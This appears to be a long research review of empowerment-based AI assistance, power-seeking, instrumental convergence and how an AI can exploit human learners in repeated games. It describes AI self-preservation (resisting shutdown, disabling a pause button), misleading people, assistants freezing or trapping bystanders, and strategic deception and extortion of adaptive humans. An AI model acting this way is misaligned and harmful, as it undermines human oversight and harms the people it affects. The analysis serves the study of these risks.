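Here β measures how reliably the human chooses better actions, and e is about 2.72. More empowerment guarantees the human a higher minimum average reward, though for a fixed β the assistant has to quadruple empowerment to double the guarantee. The average is over many possible reward functions, spread evenly across all the states of the environment, so a person with one unusual goal might gain nothing. The proof assumes that the human can eventually reach every state and that the agents look far enough ahead.

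### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Researchers have applied the idea to language models that help write code. Programmers often accept a long block of suggested code and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

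The method starts from programs that people have already written. A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation is, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose overall probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 68%, and adding the fourth would lower it to 21%, so the suggestion ends after the third. The training requires no user ratings and no guess about what the programmer is trying to build.

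Eighteen people tried both this assistant and a strong alternative, and they preferred this assistant 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them at a 31% higher rate and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests where another language model played the programmer, the success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one that had ordinary fine-tuning.

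This is the best evidence so far that real users like such assistants. It is weaker evidence about empowerment itself, because Ellis and colleagues use the predictability of text as a proxy for empowerment and never measure what the programmer can do afterward. Code suggestions also carry little risk, because the user can reject them. The experiment therefore does not show how a much more capable AI would behave if it pursued human power across many areas of life.

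### Influence over things nobody wants

Reaching a goal often means giving up options. Du and colleagues found that if they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the Lunar Lander copilot overrode the player and just hovered. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that put protecting their options above everything else would try to stop them from having the child.

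An AI can also raise empowerment by giving people control over things they do not care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a human has three steps to reach one of four goals. The AI can help with the goals, or it can block them and give the human a board of seven useless switches. With the board, the human can flip any switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With help, the human can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them. This allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so an AI that maximises empowerment will provide the board.

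Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get the outcome they intended. If two buttons each work 90% of the time and otherwise do nothing, they give the human 0.9 bits of empowerment. Swapping the wires leaves this unchanged because the outcome still depends on the button just as strongly, but a person who keeps pressing the same buttons as before never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a measure of how much events reveal about a person's goal. The swap leaves that measure unchanged while the chance of success drops from 90% to zero.

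Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, deal with both problems by putting goals back into the measure. The AI still forms no view about which goal a person has. For every goal g on a long list, it estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they tried, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. A person who can choose between two goals and be sure of reaching either has 1 bit of power. Switches that help with no goal add nothing.

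The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. In the earlier coin-toss example, the human could reach each of four outcomes with probability 1/2, which gives an empowerment of 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the human has no power by Heitzig and Potham's measure.

Heitzig and Potham's measure also accounts for human mistakes. An AI maximising it would offer a person about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where b measures how reliably the person picks the one they want, while an AI maximising empowerment would offer as many as possible. For someone who picks correctly between two options 88% of the time, b is 2, so the best number of options is about six if ζ = 2. Beyond that, the harm from extra mistakes outweighs the benefit of extra choice.

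Human mistakes also give the AI a reason to check orders before obeying them. Suppose a person errs 10% of the time, both when giving an order and when confirming it, and has a discount factor of 0.99. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, but asking a second time would not help.

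Heitzig and Potham tested their earlier version of the measure on a small grid where a locked door stood between the human and the goal. The AI treated every open cell as a possible goal for the human. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. The AI would usually let people pause it, since that ability is part of their power, but it might disable the pause button if people relied heavily on the AI. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. This is dangerous if the AI overrates its own usefulness, much like the overconfident AI in the off-switch game. The AI might also mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable,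 because they occur only when they increase human power as the AI measures it.

The approach also requires the AI to have a list of possible human goals and a model of how people would act on each, though it does not have to know a person's actual goal. Errors in either the list or the model could lead the AI to overestimate what people can do. Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and their colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective on its own.

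### Helping one person at another's expense

The experiments so far involve one human, but a home or a hospital has several, and an assistant that increases one person's power may reduce someone else's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models this by treating each agent's actions as a signal sent to its own future and everyone else's actions as noise. The more the others interfere, the less an agent can influence what happens to it.

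Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, later revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, object to empowerment-based assistance mainly because helping one person can disempower another. They built Disempower-Grid, a collection of small grid environments in which an assistant helps one human, the user, while a second human, the bystander, pursues a separate goal. Each human earns a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither loses anything when the other succeeds.

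An assistant disempowers the bystander, by their definition, if the bystander has less empowerment beside it than beside a reference assistant:

J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant) > 0

J_B is the bystander's expected empowerment, summed over time with discounting. In the experiments, the reference assistant moves at random. The definition requires neither intent nor that the bystander miss its goal.

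Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this happens. Some of the assistant's actions help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least δ. Let η be the discounted total of how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the reference assistant, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two. The bystander then loses at least ηδ − ε. For example, if η is 10, δ is 0.2 bits and ε is 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits.

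The theorem is nearly true by definition, since ε covers everything the first term leaves out. It does show that a harmful opportunity in the environment leads to harm only if the assistant takes it. How often trained assistants do so has to be measured experimentally.

### Four hundred layouts

To find out, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, each with walls, movable boxes and a user who starts out hemmed in. They used 100 layouts for each of four levels of capability. In every layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to get the user to its goal. They call the second objective goal inference, although in these experiments the assistant receives the user's goal directly. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander. (The caption of the original table has "user" by mistake.)

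| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Push boxes next to it** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push or pull boxes next to it** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box from anywhere** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

The objection is serious, because even the lowest rate is more than a quarter. But the assistant that pursued the user's goal did at least as much damage in every row. The problem therefore comes from serving one person among several, and an assistance game with a single human principal has it too. The gap between the objectives could be chance in the first two rows, but it is far too large for that in the last two.

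Greater capability sometimes made things better for the bystander. Among the assistants that increased empowerment, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box without needing a body on the grid. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so is less likely to block the bystander by accident. The rate barely changed for an assistant that already knows where the user is going, which has less use for that flexibility.

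The assistant's power to freeze the bystander for three steps had very different effects under the two objectives. When the assistant's goal was to get the user to a particular place, a moving bystander could interfere, so the assistant learned to freeze the bystander repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating three steps in which everyone else moves at random. Its estimate therefore allows for a wandering bystander, so it has little to gain by holding the bystander still. Yang and colleagues offer both explanations as hypotheses and did not, for instance, change how the assistant simulates the bystander to see whether the freezing would return.

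Two features of the set-up affect how to read the last row. The measure of empowerment covers the next three steps, exactly as long as a freeze lasts, so a bystander that has just been frozen has no measured influence. This helps explain why the rate under goal inference is so close to 100%. The random reference assistant also sometimes freezes the bystander, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless by comparison. The fall from 31% to 27% under the empowerment objective is within the margin of error.

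Yang and colleagues also examined the layouts with the worst results. One assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user. This last case counts as harm compared with a random assistant, which will sometimes move the box by luck, but not compared with an assistant that does nothing, which would also leave the bystander stuck.

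The humans in these experiments follow fixed route-planning programs and never adapt to the assistant. A real bystander might complain, take another route or resist, so the rates don't estimate what would happen in a hospital.

### Counting the bystander's power too

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the empowerment of both humans. Yang and colleagues tried this joint empowerment objective on 110 further layouts, in which each human had to pick up a key before going to the goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This rate was much higher than on the earlier layouts, which shows that it depends strongly on the environment.

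In those 106 layouts, joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward. The user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served it alone. But in one layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, both humans did better than with a random assistant.

Whether the user's loss is acceptable is partly a moral question. A nurse may well accept a slower robot if it stays out of the patients' way, while someone who has paid for a personal assistant may not. The objective gave both humans equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no neutral way to choose other weights. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which gets harder as the number of people grows.

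A plain sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh the complete loss of another's influence. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each, and the AI could raise one to 3 bits by reducing the other to zero. The total rises from 2 to 3, so the AI goes ahead. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, the same action lowers P from 0 to about −0.17, and no gain for the first person, however large, would make up for taking away the second person's last choice between two options.

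That protection can fail when more people stand to gain. With three people at 1 bit each and ξ still at 1, the AI would reduce one person to zero to raise the other two to 3 bits each. Setting ξ to 2 prevents this and protects a person's last choice against gains by up to three others. Heitzig and Potham derived the rule from fairness axioms. Their grid experiment had only one human, so it did not test how the rule works among several people.

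## How closely the two utility functions must agree

The four views disagree first about what the relation between the two agents' utility functions implies. If unrelated goals are enough to set a person and an AI against each other, someone has to give the AI goals that partly match the person's, and needs to know how closely they must match. In Harris and Suo's three-by-three grid, the POWER correlation α is about −0.5 when the reward correlation β is 0, and it stays negative until β reaches about 0.2.

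Harris and Suo gave the AI agent exactly the human's reward function with probability β, and otherwise drew an unrelated one. At a β of 0.2, one AI in five has the human's reward function and the other four have unrelated ones, rather than each AI sharing a fifth of the human's goals. Blending the two reward functions inside a single AI could produce the same β with a different α.

### Why the threshold is not a constant

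POWER is an average over reward functions, so for a mixture of two cases it is the weighted average of the POWER in each. In every state,

POWER_β = β × POWER_1 + (1 − β) × POWER_0

where the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for identical and independent rewards. Let P be a state's POWER with identical rewards, which is the same for both agents. Let H and A be the human's and the AI's POWER with independent rewards. The covariance of the two agents' POWER across the 81 joint states, which always has the same sign as α, is then a quadratic in β:

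β² Var(P) + β(1 − β) [Cov(P, H) + Cov(P, A)] + (1 − β)² Cov(H, A)

The first term is positive and the last is negative, so α has to cross zero somewhere. The crossing point depends partly on the two cross-covariances in the middle. They are large if the states that are useful when the agents share a goal are also useful to each agent when they don't.

Suppose P, H and A each have a variance of 1 and α starts at −0.5. If the cross-covariances sum to 0, α reaches zero when β² = 0.5(1 − β)², or β = 0.41. If they sum to 1, the threshold is 0.27. They cannot sum to more than 1, because H + A also has a variance of 1. Harris and Suo's threshold of 0.2 is lower than 0.27, so the three variances on their grid cannot all be equal. The table shows how the threshold changes if P has a larger variance than H and A.

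| | Cross-covariances sum to 0 | Cross-covariances as large as possible |
|---|---|---|
| **P varies as widely as H and A** | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| **P varies twice as widely (standard deviation of 2)** | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The starting value of α also differs between environments. On a larger maze, Harris and Suo found an α of −0.54 for agents with a short planning horizon and −0.32 for agents with a long one. With equal variances and cross-covariances that sum to 0, those values would give thresholds of 0.42 and 0.36. The figure of 0.2 therefore applies to one small board and one way of mixing goals, and is not a suitable target for real systems.

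### What a correlation leaves out

The human can get a terrible outcome even when β is close to 1. Suppose an AI can settle in any of 100 states. The human's rewards for these states run from 0 to 99, and the AI's are identical except that it gets 100 in the state where the human gets 0. The two reward functions have a correlation of 0.94, but the AI chooses the human's worst state. An AI with exactly opposed rewards would choose the same state, while one with unrelated goals would leave the human with 49.5 on average.

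A strongly negative correlation can be just as misleading. Suppose the AI and the human have the same favourite state, worth 99 to both, but the AI ranks the other 99 states in the reverse of the human's order. The correlation is −0.94, but the AI still goes straight to the state the human likes best.

The correlation gives every state equal weight, but an AI that maximises reward will spend its time in a few of them. The agents need to agree about the states the AI would choose, which depend on what it can reach. In the first example, an AI that could not reach the state worth 100 would choose the one worth 99, which is also the human's favourite.

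Harris and Suo acknowledge this weakness and consider the correlation unsuitable for real applications. It matters little in their own experiments because they draw the rewards for each state separately and at random, so a disastrous exception at the top of the AI's ranking is no more likely than any other pattern. But a designer's mistakes can produce exactly that pattern. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a program that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. The reward matched the designer's wishes well enough until the program learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

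### Where the conflict on the small grid comes from

Harris and Suo assume that the human's and the AI's goals are independent, which seems weak, but they also make the strong assumption that rewards attach to joint positions. The reward of a randomly drawn AI therefore depends as much on the human's position as on its own.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and neither agent could block the other, α would be zero no matter how capable the AI was. The 81 joint states contain every pair of cells exactly once, so the human's cell is independent of the AI's. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own cell, so the covariance between the two agents' POWER would be zero.

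With rewards for joint positions, the AI's POWER still depends almost entirely on its own cell, but the human's POWER is approximately f(h) − u(a), where f(h) depends on the human's cell and u(a) is larger when the AI has more options. The f(h) term adds nothing to the covariance, so the negative α must come from u(a).

If the AI's POWER depends only on its own cell, that cell must explain at least α² of the variation in the human's POWER. The minimum is a quarter when α is −0.5, and about a tenth for the far-sighted agents on the maze, whose α was −0.32.

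When Harris and Suo forbade the agents to share a cell in the maze, α rose for short-sighted agents, from −0.54 to −0.45, and fell for far-sighted agents, from −0.32 to −0.45. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand side by side, so both prefer to keep apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI had the most POWER in positions from which it could shut the human in a dead-end corridor, where the human had little POWER.

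### From disagreement to harm

Even an α of −1, the lowest possible value, does not show that the AI has made the human worse off. Suppose the human has a POWER of 0.5 in each of three states when no AI is present. With an AI, the human's POWER is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the AI's is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. α is then −1, although the AI's presence has raised the human's POWER in every state. Showing harm requires comparing the human's utility beside the trained AI with the human's utility in some reference case, as Yang and colleagues did for their bystander.

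In some games, though, disagreement about which state is better is enough to cause a conflict. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two states. In one state, the first agent gets a reward of 2 and the second gets nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The rewards depend only on the state. At each step, both agents pick 0 or 1, and the game changes state if their picks differ.

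Suppose a human and an AI play these roles. If the human always makes the same choice in a given state and the AI knows it, the AI can move the game to its own preferred state and hold it there, so the human soon earns nothing. If the human chooses at random with equal odds, either next state is equally likely whatever the AI does, and each agent earns an average of 1 per step. The agents' preferences do not change between the two cases, so the human's loss comes from being predictable to an opponent that can act on the prediction.

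### Games with a common potential

Leonardos and colleagues use the two-state game to show what falls outside a class they call Markov potential games. This class lies between fully shared and fully opposed goals. A Markov game belongs to it if there is a single function Φ, the potential, that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy, its own utility must change by exactly as much as Φ does. Each agent's utility then has the form

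V_i = Φ(all policies) + U_i(the other agents' policies)

If both agents have the same rewards, Φ is their common utility and the U terms are zero. Two agents also play a potential game if their rewards depend only on their own cells and they cannot block each other. Φ is then the sum of their two utilities.

Even when the human and the AI share a potential Φ, an AI that raises it can hurt the human, because the AI's policy also enters the human's U term. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. With the payoffs used to illustrate Leibo and colleagues' conditions, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so the number of defectors works as a potential. The table splits the human's payoff into Φ and U_H.

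| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| **Human defects** | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

If the human cooperates and the AI switches to defection, the AI gains 1. Φ rises by 1 but the human's U term falls by 4, so the human loses 3.

These games are attractive because learning in them converges. Leonardos and colleagues prove that if every agent separately adjusts its policy to increase its own utility, the agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their bound on the number of updates grows fourfold when the permitted error halves, or 64-fold if the agents have to estimate the effect of each adjustment from samples of play. But the equilibrium may be bad. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the agents' adjustments increase the potential until both agents defect.

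The same kind of learning helped every agent in a game where their interests conflicted less. Leonardos and colleagues let eight agents choose among four places, where each agent's reward rose with the number of agents in the same place. If more than four agents chose one place, all eight moved to a second state with much lower rewards, which they could leave only by spreading out two to a place. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split evenly between the two best places, and to spread out if they were in the second state. Each agent pursued only its own reward, but crowding penalized all of them equally.

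Checking each state separately is not enough to tell whether a game has a potential. The two-state game has a potential within each state, because actions there do not affect rewards, but it has no overall potential. Leonardos and colleagues also construct a game that includes a zero-sum contest and still has an overall potential, because at the next step each agent receives what the other has just earned. A game with a potential in every state cannot lack an overall one if the agents' actions have no influence on which state comes next. A powerful AI is unlikely to meet that condition, since much of its power would consist of changing what happens next.

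### Whether unrelated goals are a sensible default

Philosophers debate whether an agent with random goals would seek power, and whether to expect an AI's goals to be random. Both questions bear on using 0 as the default β.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited form of the claim that agents seek power by default. It measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one option keeps open everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. This makes survival attractive to most agents, since a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing. Free information is attractive too, since an agent can always ignore it.

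But most real choices involve trade-offs, and the ranking can then fail. In an example with ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, which avoids that outcome for certain rather than 92% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it that outcome 25% of the time rather than 11%. Predicting which option a random agent will prefer therefore requires knowing whether such agents tend to like most outcomes or only a few.

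Nearly absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can do well at almost any goal. Even then, power need not come at other people's expense. In the same paper's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any other suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and none will defer, which is roughly the position of Harris and Suo's AI with independent goals.

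Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), is more sceptical about instrumental convergence. For a single choice between two acts, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly drawn desires is as likely to prefer either one. This is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because resources are useful mainly for later choices. Over a series of choices, Gallow finds that such an agent tends to keep more choices open, leave less to chance and preserve its desires. These tendencies can be slight. In one example with three acts, the tendency to leave less to chance changes the probabilities of choosing each act from a third to about 38%, 33% and 29%.

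Keeping choices open is also different from staying alive. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six but otherwise offers the same choice again. The tendency towards more choices makes the agent more likely to play. Getting rid of people may not keep more choices open either, since other agents create many of the decisions an agent faces. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

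*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses more on how far an agent would go to get power. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank for it, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires an AI that wants power enough to disempower humanity for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are more sympathetic to arguments from instrumental convergence, accept that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. They compare such an AI to a state that competes with its neighbours but still gives some weight to their people's welfare.

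*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also argues against counting reward functions. Turner and colleagues use a theorem to argue that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that shuts down is stuck in one state. The paper replaces that state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does no harm. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By that reasoning, engineers could make an AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the Dreamland states are much alike, counting states is also a poor way to predict how it will treat shutdown.

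This reflects a doubt about treating an AI's goals as randomly drawn. A person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her did not come to that preference by chance, and the paper argues that training shapes an AI's values in a similar way. As evidence, it reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had the means, but this one does count against the idea that the model's values are random.

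Gallow has said that critics of *Instrumental Divergence* could best object to its random draw, and has asked them which other distribution they would use. There is no agreed answer, so a β of 0 is a useful reference point but a poor forecast. Developers select an AI's goals, however roughly, which probably makes β positive. Even a high β does not guarantee the human a good outcome, since the AI that chose the human's worst state out of 100 had a β of 0.94.

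One worry about powerful AI is that people may deliberately give it a difficult goal, such as a major scientific advance, and most plans that would achieve it might be dangerous. This worry does not depend on the AI having random goals. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* distinguishes this claim about most plans from instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, and argues that both depend on assumptions about the AI's psychology. In a Markov game, a modeller makes those assumptions by choosing the AI's reward function and how well the AI can pursue it.

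## Whether greater capability makes the AI more competitive

The four views also imply different effects of making the AI stronger. An AI with unrelated goals should become a more dangerous rival, while one that shares the human's goal should become a better assistant. Researchers can test these predictions for only one form of capability at a time. The best evidence concerns how far ahead the AI plans, how quickly it learns and how deeply it reasons about the other agent.

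### A longer planning horizon

Harris and Suo used a maze of 31 cells to test the effect of the planning horizon. In the first version, the agents can share a cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. The agents have independent rewards and the same discount factor, either 0.1 or 0.99. The next step accounts for 90% of an agent's POWER at 0.1 and 1% at 0.99.

In the second version, the agents cannot share a cell, so there are 31 × 30 = 930 joint states and each agent can block the other. The table gives the POWER correlation α for each combination.

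| | Short horizon (γ = 0.1) | Long horizon (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents can share a cell** | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| **Agents cannot share a cell** | −0.45 | −0.45 |

In all four cases, the agents tended to disagree about which states were useful. By itself, a longer horizon weakened this disagreement when the agents could pass through each other and made no difference when they could not.

The two values of −0.45 have different causes. For short-sighted agents, the ban on sharing a cell creates a common interest in staying apart. Harris and Suo compare two states in which the human stands in the same place and the AI is either next to the human in a corridor or at a junction. When the agents can share a cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with the AI at the junction, where the AI has more options. When they cannot share a cell, the order reverses, to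 0.640 and 0.651, because the AI in the corridor now blocks the human's path, and the AI loses options there too.

When the agents are far-sighted, the ban lets the AI trap the human in the maze's dead-end corridor. The AI probably gains from this because rewards depend on both agents' positions, and deciding whether the human gets out gives it some control over the human's position.

In one of Harris and Suo's examples, the AI is two steps away from closing the trap. Rewards from the third step onwards make up 1% of POWER when γ is 0.1 and 98% when γ is 0.99, so only a far-sighted AI has much to gain. In unpublished runs, they noticed that signs of the trap appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. The delay alone cannot explain the abruptness, because rewards from the third step onwards already make up 81% of POWER at 0.9. They suggest studying how common such sudden changes are.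 If these changes are common, tests on slightly less far-sighted agents could miss a serious conflict.

These experiments lengthened both agents' horizons together, so they do not show what a far-sighted AI would do to a short-sighted human, which is closer to what people usually mean by a more capable AI. Leibo and colleagues' agents also had equal horizons, and they defected more when they planned further ahead. In their games an agent could remove a rival or claim prey, so foresight may do more harm where there are resources to take.

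### Learning speed and commitment

In Harris and Suo's model, the AI's advantage is that it learns after the human has stopped. But fast learning is not always an advantage, because an opponent can steer an agent that adapts, as the following game shows. Each cell lists the AI's reward first.

| | Human goes Left | Human goes Right |
|---|---|---|
| **AI goes Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **AI goes Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

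The AI gets 1 more by going Up than by going Down, whatever the human does. A human who knows this goes Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, where each agent gets 1.

The AI can do better by committing to a policy and letting the human respond. If it commits to Down, the human goes Right, so the AI gets 2 and the human still gets 1. The AI does even better by mixing Up and Down. If it goes Up with probability p, the human earns p by going Left and 1 − p by going Right. The human therefore goes Right if p is below one half, and the AI earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. As p approaches one half, the AI's reward approaches 2.5 and the human's falls to 0.5.

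The 2.5 is the AI's Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to a policy when the follower best-responds to it. The AI does not have to announce its policy if the human learns from experience. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study an optimiser that repeatedly plays a game against a no-regret learner. Over a long game, such a learner does almost as well on average as if it had always played its best single action. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get an average reward as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value, whichever no-regret method the learner uses. The proof assumes that the learner has no action it could always replace with others without losing reward.

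The optimiser achieves this by making Right slightly better than Left for the learner. If the AI goes Up 49% of the time, the human earns 0.51 by going Right and 0.49 by going Left, and so loses 0.02 in each round of going Left. A no-regret learner's total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the share of rounds in which it goes Left shrinks towards zero and the AI's average reward approaches 2.49.

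This can take a long time. Suppose the human's total regret after T rounds is √T, or 100 after 10,000 rounds. If each mistake lowers the human's payoff by 0.02, the human may have gone Left in half of those rounds, which would reduce the AI's average payoff to about 1.5. An AI that goes Up only 40% of the time raises that loss to 0.2 per mistake, so the human goes Left in at most 5% of the rounds and the AI averages at least 2.3. The human then averages about 0.6. Few people face the same decision 10,000 times, so in practice an AI would have to leave the human a larger share.

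*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) concludes that a learner is a more profitable opponent than another optimiser, because a player's Stackelberg value is at least as high as its reward in any equilibrium. The guarantee covers only one learner, though. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser earns less than its Stackelberg value, so an AI that deals with several people at once may have less of an advantage over them.

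In the example, the human loses because the human is the one who adapts. If the human committed to Left and the AI had to respond, the AI would go Up and both would get 1. Harris and Suo's human agent also sticks to a fixed policy, but this doesn't help because it chose that policy for an AI that moves at random. In unpublished early tests, Harris and Suo found that the trained AI could exploit a human agent even more easily if that agent had learned alongside a predictable AI.

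### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

In the Up-Down game, the AI cannot average more than 2.5 in the long run. Deng and colleagues prove that the Stackelberg value is also the most the optimiser can average in the long run if any of these conditions holds: the learner has only two actions, the two players' rewards always add up to the same total, or the learner has no swap regret. A learner has no swap regret if it could not have done much better by replacing one action with another in every round where it chose the first.

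With three actions, the optimiser can sometimes do better by changing its behaviour partway through. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a game against a learner that almost always picks the action with the best total record so far. The optimiser's reward again comes first.

| | Learner goes Left | Learner goes Middle | Learner goes Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser goes Top** | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
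| **Optimiser goes Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the optimiser plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. In the first half, the learner settles on Left, whose total payoff is slightly positive. In the second half, Left loses 1 per round and its total soon turns negative. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its large deficit from the first half lasts until the end. The learner therefore chooses Right, whose total is exactly 0, and the optimiser earns 2 per round. Over the whole game, the optimiser averages about 1 per round, compared with its Stackelberg value of 0.

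The learner has almost no regret by the usual measure, since no single action would have earned it much more than 0 over the whole game. It does have swap regret, because it would have done better by playing Middle in the rounds when it chose Right. A person who gave more weight to recent events would notice the change sooner.

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) call the extra reward from such tactics the deception bonus. They compare the tactics to those of a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to bet. The main opponent they study assumes that the future will resemble the past and always picks the action with the best record.

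To measure how much deception usually helps, they generated 500 random games for each setting, with rewards between −1 and 1. In zero-sum games, the bonus was substantial, rising with the number of actions and roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. When they drew the two players' rewards independently, the bonus was consistently low. Those games are a simple counterpart of Harris and Suo's independent goals, so the result suggests that an AI whose goals are unrelated to the human's often has little to gain from deception.

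This is only partly reassuring for the human, because the bonus counts only what the AI gains beyond its Stackelberg value. The AI can already halve the human's reward by openly committing to a policy, as in the Up-Down game. The AI's gain may also differ from the human's loss.

The large bonus in zero-sum games does not contradict Deng and colleagues' ceiling, because the two results involve different learners. In matching pennies, an opponent that always plays the action with the best record so far is completely predictable, so the AI can win every round and the opponent builds up a great deal of regret. A no-regret learner has to avoid such losses, usually by choosing partly at random.

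Deception can also require a lot of patience and calculation. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game with only five actions for the optimiser, which must play 12,900 rounds earning nothing before it can earn a large reward in the next round, so an AI with a short planning horizon would never start. They also prove that finding even a roughly optimal plan against the main opponent they study is NP-hard, including in zero-sum games, although exact methods work when the game is small or the opponent's memory is short.

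### Extortion and cooperation between learners

A patient agent can also use a learner's adaptability to get cooperation on unequal terms. Suppose a human and an AI repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Mutual cooperation then earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. The AI cooperates 80% of the time after the human cooperates and never after the human defects. If the human cooperates in a fraction c of the rounds, the average rewards are

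H: 2 × 0.8c − c = 0.6c

AI: 2c − 0.8c = 1.2c

The human earns the most by always cooperating, which gives the human 0.6 and the AI 1.2. Game theorists call this extortion. The human earns more than under mutual defection but less than under full mutual cooperation.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents can discover extortion through trial and error. They gave some agents a memory of many past games, long enough to observe how another agent's policy changes as it learns. These learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, which considered only the current game. When two learning-aware agents trained against each other, they shifted from extortion to cooperation. Each earned more by cooperating because the other rewarded it for doing so.

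Whether the agents cooperated depended on which other agents they trained with. In a mixed group, the presence of naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to try something besides defection, and encounters between learning-aware agents turned extortion into cooperation. Groups with only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

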